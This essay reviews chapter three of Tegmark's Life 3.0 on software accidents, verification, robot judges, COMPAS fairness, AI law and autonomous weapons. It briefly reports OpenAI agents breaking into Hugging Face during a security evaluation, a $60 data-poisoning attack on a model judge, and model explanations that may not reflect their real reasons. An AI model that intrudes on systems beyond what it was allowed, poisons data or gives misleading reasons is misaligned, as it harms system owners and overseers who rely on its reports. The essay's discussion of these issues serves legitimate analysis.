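# Chapter three of Max Tegmark's Life 3.0: software failures, law, autonomous weapons and jobs

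## The chapter's four questions and its lessons from software accidents

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Knopf, 2017) is a book for general readers by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark sorts life into three stages. Bacteria (Life 1.0) cannot redesign their bodies or their behaviour within a lifetime, humans (Life 2.0) can learn new behaviour, and a future AI (Life 3.0) might redesign both its software and its hardware. Much of the book is about the distant future, but the third chapter covers the near future.

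Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the opportunities and dangers of AI. The conference produced a research agenda and an open letter of support that more than 8,000 people signed.

Tegmark asks four questions in the third chapter. How can engineers make AI systems robust, so that they do what people want without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked? How can we make legal systems fairer and more efficient, and help them keep pace with technology? How can we make weapons smarter without starting an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons? And how can automation raise prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose?

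### Learning from accidents

Tegmark approaches the robustness question through history. People invented fire, repeatedly burned things down, and then invented the fire extinguisher and the fire department. They invented the car, crashed it, and added seat belts. Learning from mistakes worked because the accidents did less harm than the technology did good. Tegmark argues that this approach fails once a technology is so powerful that a single accident could outweigh all its benefits, as an accidental nuclear war might. The closer a technology comes to that point, the more society should spend on preventing accidents that have never happened, which is why reactor safety already gets more money than mousetrap safety.

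The argument is hard to fault as a conditional, but the chapter's evidence fits it awkwardly. Nearly every case is an accident that people investigated and learned from, and it involved old software that, as Tegmark admits, almost nobody would call AI. None of the cases shows where the dangerous threshold lies. They can help sort failures by cause, and readers can check Tegmark's sorting because most of the accidents led to an official report.

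The categories come from the Puerto Rico agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which divides robustness into four areas. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?"). Validation means checking that the specification and its assumptions were the right ones ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means protecting the system against deliberate attack. Control means that a human operator can monitor the system and change its behaviour when needed, or in the agenda's words, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

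The agenda also includes a point about verification that the book leaves out. A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is valid, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate a bad ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because "desirable" has no formal definition.

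### Rockets and trading programs

Tegmark's lead example for verification is Ariane 5, the European rocket that broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The chapter's explanation, that software handled a number too large for the 16 bits available, is correct but incomplete. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. Its software tried to convert a 64-bit number, related to horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running identical software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

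The routine that failed served no purpose in flight. It aligned the unit before launch, and engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. On Ariane 4 the number could never grow large enough to cause an error, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The specification also required the processor to stop after any such error, so the supplier delivered what was specified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors". In the agenda's terms, φ was an Ariane 4 flight path, and a proof based on it might well have succeeded, so the Ariane 5 failure was at least half a validation problem.

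The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is a clearer example of a verification failure, because the specification was correct and the code violated it. Tegmark gets the details wrong, dating the loss two years after Ariane 5 and describing a 445% error in the control of engine thrust. NASA lost the craft on 23 September 1999, more than three years after Ariane 5, and the engine itself worked. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), ground software supplied thruster data in pound-seconds where the requirements called for newton-seconds. The figures were therefore too low by a factor of 4.45, or about 78%, which made the navigators' estimate of the trajectory wrong. Small errors accumulated over nine months, and the orbiter came within about 57 kilometres of Mars instead of the planned 226. The board put the lowest survivable altitude at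 80 kilometres. In *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), a later safety bulletin, NASA blamed a checking process that never confirmed that the navigation software met its requirements.

Tegmark writes that Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after deploying unverified software, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US securities regulator's order against the firm, puts the loss at over $460 million. Knight's new code for its order router reused a flag that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the servers. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so the flag activated the old function there. Years earlier, Knight had moved that function's share-counting step without retesting it, and as a result the server could not detect when an order was complete.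 It generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders, leading to more than 4 million trades. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse.

Verification would have saved the firm if it had included checking that every server ran the specified program. Proving the new code correct would not have been enough, because seven servers ran it correctly and the problem was on the eighth. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the episode.

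The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 had no missing file to find. US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded. Regulators traced the start to an investor's program for selling stock-index futures, which sold more as trading volume rose, as CNNMoney reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). High volume usually means willing buyers. That afternoon much of it came from fast traders passing contracts among themselves, and the program went on selling. Some shares changed hands at a penny or at $100,000. Those prices came from "stub quotes", placeholders that dealers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. (Tegmark names Procter & Gamble as one of the shares that swung between those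 extremes. It fell to about $39.)

Even if every program involved had been proved to meet its specification, the crash would still have happened, because the programs' assumptions about the market had stopped being true. Tegmark's example is the assumption that a stock with a reported price of one cent is worth one cent. Regulators addressed this by banning stub quotes and introducing automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too fast. The pauses help even when nobody has foreseen the cause. The case is a little less clear-cut than the chapter suggests, because in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. If they were right, the crash was partly a security failure.

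### Self-driving cars

Tegmark also classes the early crashes of self-driving cars as validation problems. In February 2016, a Google car pulled out in front of a bus on the assumption that the bus driver would yield. That May, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck trailer after its software failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from the bright sky. Autopilot's design also relied on the driver paying attention.

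A footnote qualifies the Tesla case by stating that Autopilot reduces crashes by 40% when it is on. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published that number in January 2017 when it closed its investigation of that fatal crash. But NHTSA had compared crash rates before and after the installation of one component, Autosteer, as TechRadar's *Tesla crash rate fell 40% after Autopilot's Autosteer feature was installed* reports. The comparison did not isolate the time when drivers had the system on. A critic in The Drive's *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* added that NHTSA did not seem to have separated Autosteer's effect from that of automatic emergency braking.

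Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems Corporation, a small statistics firm, had to sue for the underlying data. In *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), he judged the regulator's conclusion "not well-founded". Among cars with complete mileage records, the crash rate had risen by 59%, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. Tesla objected, in Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*, that this subset held only 5,714 of 43,781 vehicles. The objection is fair, and it means that 59% is no more reliable a measure of Autosteer than 40% was. But it doesn't make the 40% figure any more reliable, so the footnote should be removed.

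The larger hope in the chapter is that self-driving cars could eliminate at least 90% of road deaths, because human error causes almost all crashes. This inference leaves out the errors that machines make. Still, fully driverless cars have done well. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo employs the lead researchers, and the data end in January 2025. The data also cover too few miles to test the claim about deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles and would be expected to cause less than one in 56.7 million. The hope looks much more plausible than it did in 2017 for the kinds of city street where these cars operate.

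### When the operator cannot see the problem

Control failures begin when the people formally in charge misunderstand what is happening in the system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. Operators relied on a panel light that they thought showed the valve's position, but it showed only whether a signal had been sent to close the valve. The presidential commission under John Kemeny confirmed this in its 1979 report and described how the operators, believing that the system held too much water, cut back the emergency cooling. The commission put more weight on poor training and procedures than on the light, so a better light would have solved only part of the problem.

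Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Tegmark quotes the official finding that the crew never understood that they were stalling, and mentions experts who thought an angle-of-attack indicator might have helped. The French investigators (BEA) recommended that regulators consider requiring one. Tegmark describes the instrument as showing that the nose points too far up, but the angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Flight 447 it stayed above 35 degrees while the nose was raised by less than half that, so the crew could see little sign of it from the cockpit.

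The chapter would have benefited from a detail in the BEA's final report (2012). Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving a surprised crew to fly an aircraft whose behavior confused them. At very low measured speeds the stall warning then stopped, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The warning system met its specification but misled the crew about how to recover. Russell and colleagues treat such handovers as a distinct research problem, asking when control should pass to a person and which decisions most deserve that person's attention. The chapter returns to the problem in its discussion of weapons, with the example of the USS Vincennes, a warship whose crew shot down an airliner.

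### Proving software correct

Tegmark's main security example, Heartbleed, was also a verification problem. From 2012 to 2014, a length check was accidentally missing from a widely used encryption library, which let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords. Russell and colleagues expected formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program satisfies a written specification, to remove many such flaws but not all, because a proof's guarantee depends on its assumptions being true.

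Tegmark predicts in the chapter that AI will help to automate such proofs. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer's memory and processes. The example does not fit the forecast, because Klein and colleagues (*seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel*, 2009) wrote the proof by hand with an interactive proof assistant, software that checks each logical step. They proved that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, meets its specification, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code are correct. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, more work than most software makers could take on.

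Tegmark has since put much of his hope in AI making verification easier. In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro proposed running powerful AI only inside systems with proofs of compliance. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a short, simple program can check one, so people could use a proof from an AI they do not trust.

Two years later, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested how well language models could do "vericoding", which means generating a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Their benchmark, described in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In Dafny an automated solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the model must supply far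 more of it. On an older test, which asks only for the proof of an existing Dafny program, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

By 2026 AI was writing machine-checked proofs for much harder problems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in September. Ordinary software is messier than mathematics, but the forecast about automated proof has come true. Getting the specification right, the step that failed with Ariane 5, is still a problem. The vericoding models were given their specifications. Somebody still has to write φ and ψ for a hospital or a power grid, and no proof can certify that they got it right, for reasons given in Tegmark's own 2015 agenda.

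In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for Physics Today, the physicist Brian Keating (2018) found Tegmark's overall case for caution persuasive but complained of too much praise for Elon Musk and too many plugs for FLI. He also wrote that Tegmark "suggests that future AI will be superresilient, immune to software bugs". The third chapter does not support this. Tegmark argues there that AI *needs* to be unhackable before anyone puts it in charge of weapons or infrastructure, and in the same passage he writes of rolling his eyes at claims that some new system is 100% secure. Keating also cites the death of a Ford worker struck by a robot in 1979 as a disaster caused by code errors, but Tegmark attributes it to a false assumption that nobody was there, not to a bug. A charge of overconfidence would have more force against the 2023 paper, which has "the only path" in its title.

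### Attack and defence

Attackers also look for the flaws that verification tools are meant to find. Tegmark warned that better AI would find new vulnerabilities and carry out more sophisticated hacks, and in 2017 he saw little sign that defence was winning. The chapter's passage on cyberwar gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which made Iranian nuclear centrifuges tear themselves apart. The more automated a country is, the more such targets it has, from driverless cars to power grids, and an enemy could cripple it without building any weapons of its own. Tegmark therefore thought that one of the most crucial short-term goals for AI was to make sure defence prevails.

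The chapter's warning about more sophisticated hacks has held up. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Defenders can use the same abilities. Russell and colleagues suggested applying machine learning to detect intrusions, analyse malware and find exploitable flaws in other programs' code. An early search might have found the "Bashdoor" bug, one of Tegmark's examples, which sat in Unix computers from 1989 until 2014. But attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders still have to write a repair and get people to install it.

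## Robot judges and laws for machines

The chapter's second question is about law. Tegmark first considers how courts apply it, then what it should contain now that machines make decisions.

The case for a "robojudge", Tegmark's word for an AI system that decides legal cases, starts from the idea that a trial is a kind of computation that takes in evidence and laws and produces a decision, so in principle a machine could do it. Every copy would be identical, so every defendant would face the same judge. It would never tire, and it could draw on as much knowledge of patents or forensic science as the case required. A court could run one copy for each pending case, so nobody would have to wait. Trials would cost less, and expensive lawyers would have less room to skew the result, which would help a start-up against a multinational.

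Tegmark illustrates the bias of human courts with Byron De La Beckwith, who murdered the civil rights leader Medgar Evers in 1963. Two all-white Mississippi juries failed to convict him the next year, and another jury convicted him in 1994 on essentially the same physical evidence. The injustice was real, but the example is odd because the juries failed, not the judges. A robojudge would have helped only if it had replaced the jury too.

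Tegmark also has doubts about robojudges. They could have bugs, and with prison terms and fortunes at stake, people would have strong reasons to hack them. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and a convicted person deserves a better explanation than that the system learned its answer from a lot of data. The data could also make the system biased. The chapter describes three possible roles for AI without choosing between them: advising human judges, issuing rulings that people can appeal to a human, or having the final say, even over death sentences.

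### The hungry judges

As evidence of human frailty, Tegmark cites a "controversial 2012 study" of Israeli judges who denied about 35% of parole requests right after breakfast and over 85% right before lunch. The study came out in 2011. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. Within each session the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero, and after a break it returned to about 65%. The authors suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier option, which is to refuse. (Almost half of the refusals were postponements, usually for about a month, so "denied" is a little strong.)

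This reading requires the order of cases to be arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was, because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge knew nothing about the next case. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They found that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who get parole less often, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern held when they controlled for legal representation. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) points out that they did not report whether the effect had shrunk. They also had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days.

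A judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern, according to a simulation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016). Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If the judge wants to stop at a certain time and avoids starting cases that look too long, the last rulings before a break would be mostly refusals. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones. The long case the judge put off would open the next session, which helps to explain the jump in favourable rulings after the break.

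Two of the original authors have since returned to the same parole system with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, found that the approval rate fell from about 60% to around 30% over a session, across 804 rulings. Neither the presence of lawyers nor the judges' planning seemed to explain the decline. Rulings probably do change as a session goes on, but the effect is about half as large as in the 2011 paper. There is still some doubt about the order of cases, because officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random, which is not how the 2011 paper describes it.

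Even if the effect is real, it is a weak argument for robojudges, because the mandatory breaks that Meier and colleagues suggest would be much cheaper. Tegmark could have made a stronger case from the differences between asylum judges, which meal breaks won't fix. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated decisions, cites studies in which these judges' decisions differed enormously even though the courts assigned their cases at random.

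### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

Tegmark cites a 2016 finding that software for predicting reoffending was biased against African Americans. The software, COMPAS, is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with what 7,214 defendants did over the next two years. It counted any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with the first row calculated from its counts.

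| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of reoffenders the score missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of non-reoffenders the score flagged | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica's main complaint was about the last row, which shows that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), relied on the second row, where the groups differ little. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that ProPublica's error rates took no account of the groups' different rates of reoffending.

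Both sides could be right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that links the four rows:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

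The identity follows from counting the people in each category. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 will reoffend. A score with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 correctly flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 583 people in all, 233 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 233 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 47%. In another group of 1,000, only 200 will reoffend. With the same PPV and FNR, the score correctly flags 140 of them and flags 233 people in all, 93 of them wrongly. Because this group has 800 non-reoffenders, the false positive rate is only about 12%.

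Flagged people are therefore equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no score can make all three measures equal unless its flags are never wrong or it flags no reoffenders.

Different rates of reoffending explain only part of the gap in Broward County. If white defendants had reoffended at the black rate, with their PPV and FNR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 38%, still below the 45% for black defendants. The score also caught a much larger share of black reoffenders than white ones, but with more false positives. The reoffending rates may also be wrong. ProPublica measured new arrests, and if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the black rate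 is too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found a data-processing mistake that kept too many reoffenders in the two-year data. This inflated the reoffending rates but did not affect the false positive rates.

Tegmark hoped that programmers could make robojudges treat everyone equally. COMPAS applies one formula to everyone, but that is only one kind of equality. Somebody has to decide which kind matters most before anyone can program it, and better engineering can't settle that choice. This is a validation problem, like choosing the right requirement for a robot vacuum cleaner. The same arithmetic applies to human judges, but nobody publishes their false positive rates.

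Tegmark also asks whether a system that links reoffending to sex or race would need reprogramming. For sex, the Broward data suggest that ignoring the link can also be a problem. Among people with high scores, 61% of men reoffended but only 48% of women, so a score that treats men and women alike overstates women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

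Tegmark's worry about inscrutable reasoning also applied to COMPAS, though the cause was a company's secrecy rather than a neural network. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe would not disclose its calculations, so defendants could not check them. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which tried to reconstruct the formula, concluded that the scores may often be wrong because someone miscalculated them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in 2016 that judges could consider COMPAS at sentencing, as long as the score did not decide the sentence and came with written warnings. Chatziathanasiou notes that such warnings do very little to stop people relying too much on a machine.

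### Language models as judges

Robojudges were hypothetical in 2017, but researchers can now test something close to one. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. It simulated an appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. None of the prompts they tried made it behave more like the judges.

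Eric Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This is close to the judge Tegmark imagined. Posner still prefers human judges, partly because they temper rules with experience. He also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. If so, a well-written opinion doesn't answer Tegmark's question about inscrutable reasoning, though people may think it does.

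The consistency also disappears when the court changes models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of five systems on an old legal question, whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended a breach every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. To be identical, Tegmark's robojudges would all have to run on the same model, and whoever picked it would in effect be choosing between theories of contract.

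Some research is relevant to the small litigants Tegmark hoped to help. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether someone's behaviour was legally "reasonable". The models mostly tracked the human answers but favoured the government and corporations more. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, that private interests shape these models. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models also showed human-like biases, with a weaker halo effect than people but a stronger tendency to see victims as virtuous.

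Tegmark expected robojudges to be harder for savvy lawyers to sway. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue that this isn't quite the right goal, because a good judge is open to argument but doesn't always side with the more skilful advocate. They therefore test models on 15 appeals that divided the human judges, and vary the quality of the advocates to see how much it affects the rulings. Earlier research that they cite found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade.

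An attacker might be able to hack a robot judge without touching the court's computers, by planting false facts in the model's training data. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google scientists on this method, which could cost as little as $60, spent on expired web domains.

### How far courts have gone

AI in courts is still mostly used to advise human judges, the first of Tegmark's three degrees. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and more than two million pending cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. A district with typical exposure to judges who had both the tool and the specific training resolved 6.3%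 more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, so the judges do not seem to have traded quality for speed. The gain is useful but far short of clearing every case in parallel, and it depended on the training, which steered judges towards editing and summarising and away from open legal questions, where a model's errors are harder to catch.

The model can also go a step further and draft the judgment, while the human judge remains responsible for it. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, call such drafts "simulated judgments". The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The system drafts an award and a human arbitrator reviews it before it takes effect, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop.

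Arbitration is a sensible place to try robot judges, because both parties have to agree to it. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that traffic court might be another. Lat was contesting a ticket and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". Neither example helps much with criminal trials, where a defendant cannot choose another court.

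European law leaves little room for the third degree. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies as high-risk AI that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law, and imposes duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. According to its preamble, a human must still make the final decision. The duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for this category.

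### Cars that carry insurance, machines that own property

Tegmark then turns to what the laws should contain. He jokes that if driverless cars halve America's 32,000 annual road deaths, carmakers may get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The usual candidates for liability when such a car causes a crash are the occupants, the owner and the manufacturer. The legal scholar David Vladeck proposed holding the car itself liable and requiring it to carry its own insurance. Safe models would then be cheap to insure, while high premiums would make dangerous ones too expensive to own.

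Courts have continued to hold people and companies liable. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The jury could divide the blame between company and driver because Autopilot was only assisting the driver, but a driverless taxi has no driver to blame. Britain prepared for this with a 2018 law under which the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. This achieves most of what Vladeck wanted without making the car a legal party.

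Tegmark asks why machines shouldn't own money and property if cars can hold insurance policies. A computer that owned property could trade shares and pay people to work for it, and machines might end up owning most of the economy. He adds that corporations, which are not human either, already own most of it. But under the British law a person or a company can hold the policy, so insuring cars doesn't have to lead to machines owning property.

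Several American states have since tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws prevent an AI system from owning a bank account in its own name. They don't obviously prevent a company from owning the account while an AI system makes all the decisions, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow a company with no human members at all. Tegmark's comparison with corporations may therefore turn out to be the practical route. (The chapter goes on to ask about votes for machines, and notices the difficulty that a rich program could make a trillion copies of itself before polling day.)

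### Faked evidence and privacy

Tegmark foresaw that AI would produce realistic fake videos of people committing crimes. People might then vote for a government that tracks everyone at all times, because the records would give innocent people an alibi. Tegmark weighs this benefit against the danger that such a state could become a dictatorship, and raises a similar worry about brain scans that detect lies.

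In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The chapter does not mention that once fakes are common, people can also disown genuine recordings. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded remarks by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, might be deepfakes, but the judge was not persuaded.

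So far, courts have looked to the rules of evidence to deal with deepfakes, not to mass surveillance. A committee on the US federal rules drafted a provision on deepfakes in 2025 but held it in reserve, partly because judges had seen few cases. A separate proposal, released for public comment that August, would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that no expert presents. Tegmark's alibi state would not solve the problem, because someone could fake the tracking records too.

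### From insight to oversight

Tegmark presents both sides of the debate over whether governments should regulate AI research, without picking one. Some researchers opposed all regulation, arguing that it would delay life-saving inventions and drive the work underground or abroad. Musk argued at the Puerto Rico conference that before regulating AI, governments needed officials with enough technical knowledge to follow its progress and steer it later if necessary. He added that rules can help an industry, because safety standards for driverless cars might prevent the accidents that turn the public against them. Careful companies might also welcome rules that bind their careless competitors.

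In March 2023, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree to pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company the same year. In October 2025, FLI organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

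This goes far beyond insight, but it fits the chapter's opening argument about accidents better than the neutral passage on regulation does. Anyone who believes advanced AI is too dangerous to learn about by trial and error has good reason to want rules before the first accident. But the objection that research would move abroad still applies, and a ban in one country would not answer it.

Existing laws require much less. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In the United States, binding rules for such models have come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law. In December 2025 President Trump responded to the spread of state AI laws by ordering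 the Justice Department to challenge them in court. None of these laws requires a company to prove that a frontier model will be safe before training it.

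## The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons

The chapter's third question is how to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. Tegmark writes partly as a campaigner. In July 2015 he and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote an open letter against such weapons, and the chapter reprints most of it.

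Tegmark wanted leading AI researchers to sign so nobody could dismiss the letter as the work of pacifists. He expected professional associations to refuse to share their mailing lists for a political purpose. Instead, he gathered researchers' names online and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to find their email addresses. Within 24 hours and for $54, he had a list of hundreds of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One of them, the AI professor Toby Walsh, emailed the others and helped lead the campaign. Russell and Walsh announced the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires.

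The letter had about 1,500 signatures when it was released on 28 July 2015. In a post dated 29 July, *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 researchers and more than 11,000 other people. A later, undated count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) was 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. By May 2026 the total on FLI's website was 34,378.

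### The argument of the letter

Tegmark and Russell set aside most of the debate about whether robots would fight better or worse than soldiers. They argued from what an arms race would lead to:

1. Autonomous weapons will be feasible "within years, not decades".
2. They need no costly or scarce raw materials, unlike nuclear weapons. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is almost inevitable, and mass production will make the weapons cheap.
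3. Cheap weapons will reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords.
4. They are ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing members of one ethnic group, so the race would be bad for humanity.

The book leaves out the last paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which contains the demand for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". "Meaningful human control" is a standard for how much human judgement a use of force must involve, and governments still disagree about what it requires. The ban would not cover cruise missiles, or drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions.

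The letter's argument applies even if the weapons work well. Other campaigners relied more on the assumption that they would work badly. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, warned that AI might fail to tell civilians from combatants, that enemies could hack or fool it, and that nobody would be responsible for its mistakes. Better engineering could fix the first two problems, but it would strengthen the letter's argument, because a weapon that reliably finds the right person is more useful to an assassin.

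The second step is the weak point. Cheap, ordinary parts make an arms race more likely, but they also make a ban harder to enforce and might let terrorists build the weapons without waiting for a major power to develop them.

### Three cases for a human in the loop

The chapter leads up to the letter with three cases in which a person had to approve an attack or report one.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain thought an Iranian F-14 was diving towards the ship, but the airliner was climbing from Bandar Abbas (the chapter wrongly says Tehran) on its regular route with its civilian transponder on. Tegmark blames a confusing interface. The ship's Aegis combat system had given the airliner's old track number to a US plane that was descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. The US Navy's investigation put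 more of the blame on people. It found that Aegis had recorded the climb correctly, and that stress may have distorted the crew's reading of the data. In both accounts, a human approved the shot. Human approval is a poor safeguard when the person has a few minutes to decide and depends on the machine for the facts. The chapter describes the same control problem in nuclear plants and cockpits.

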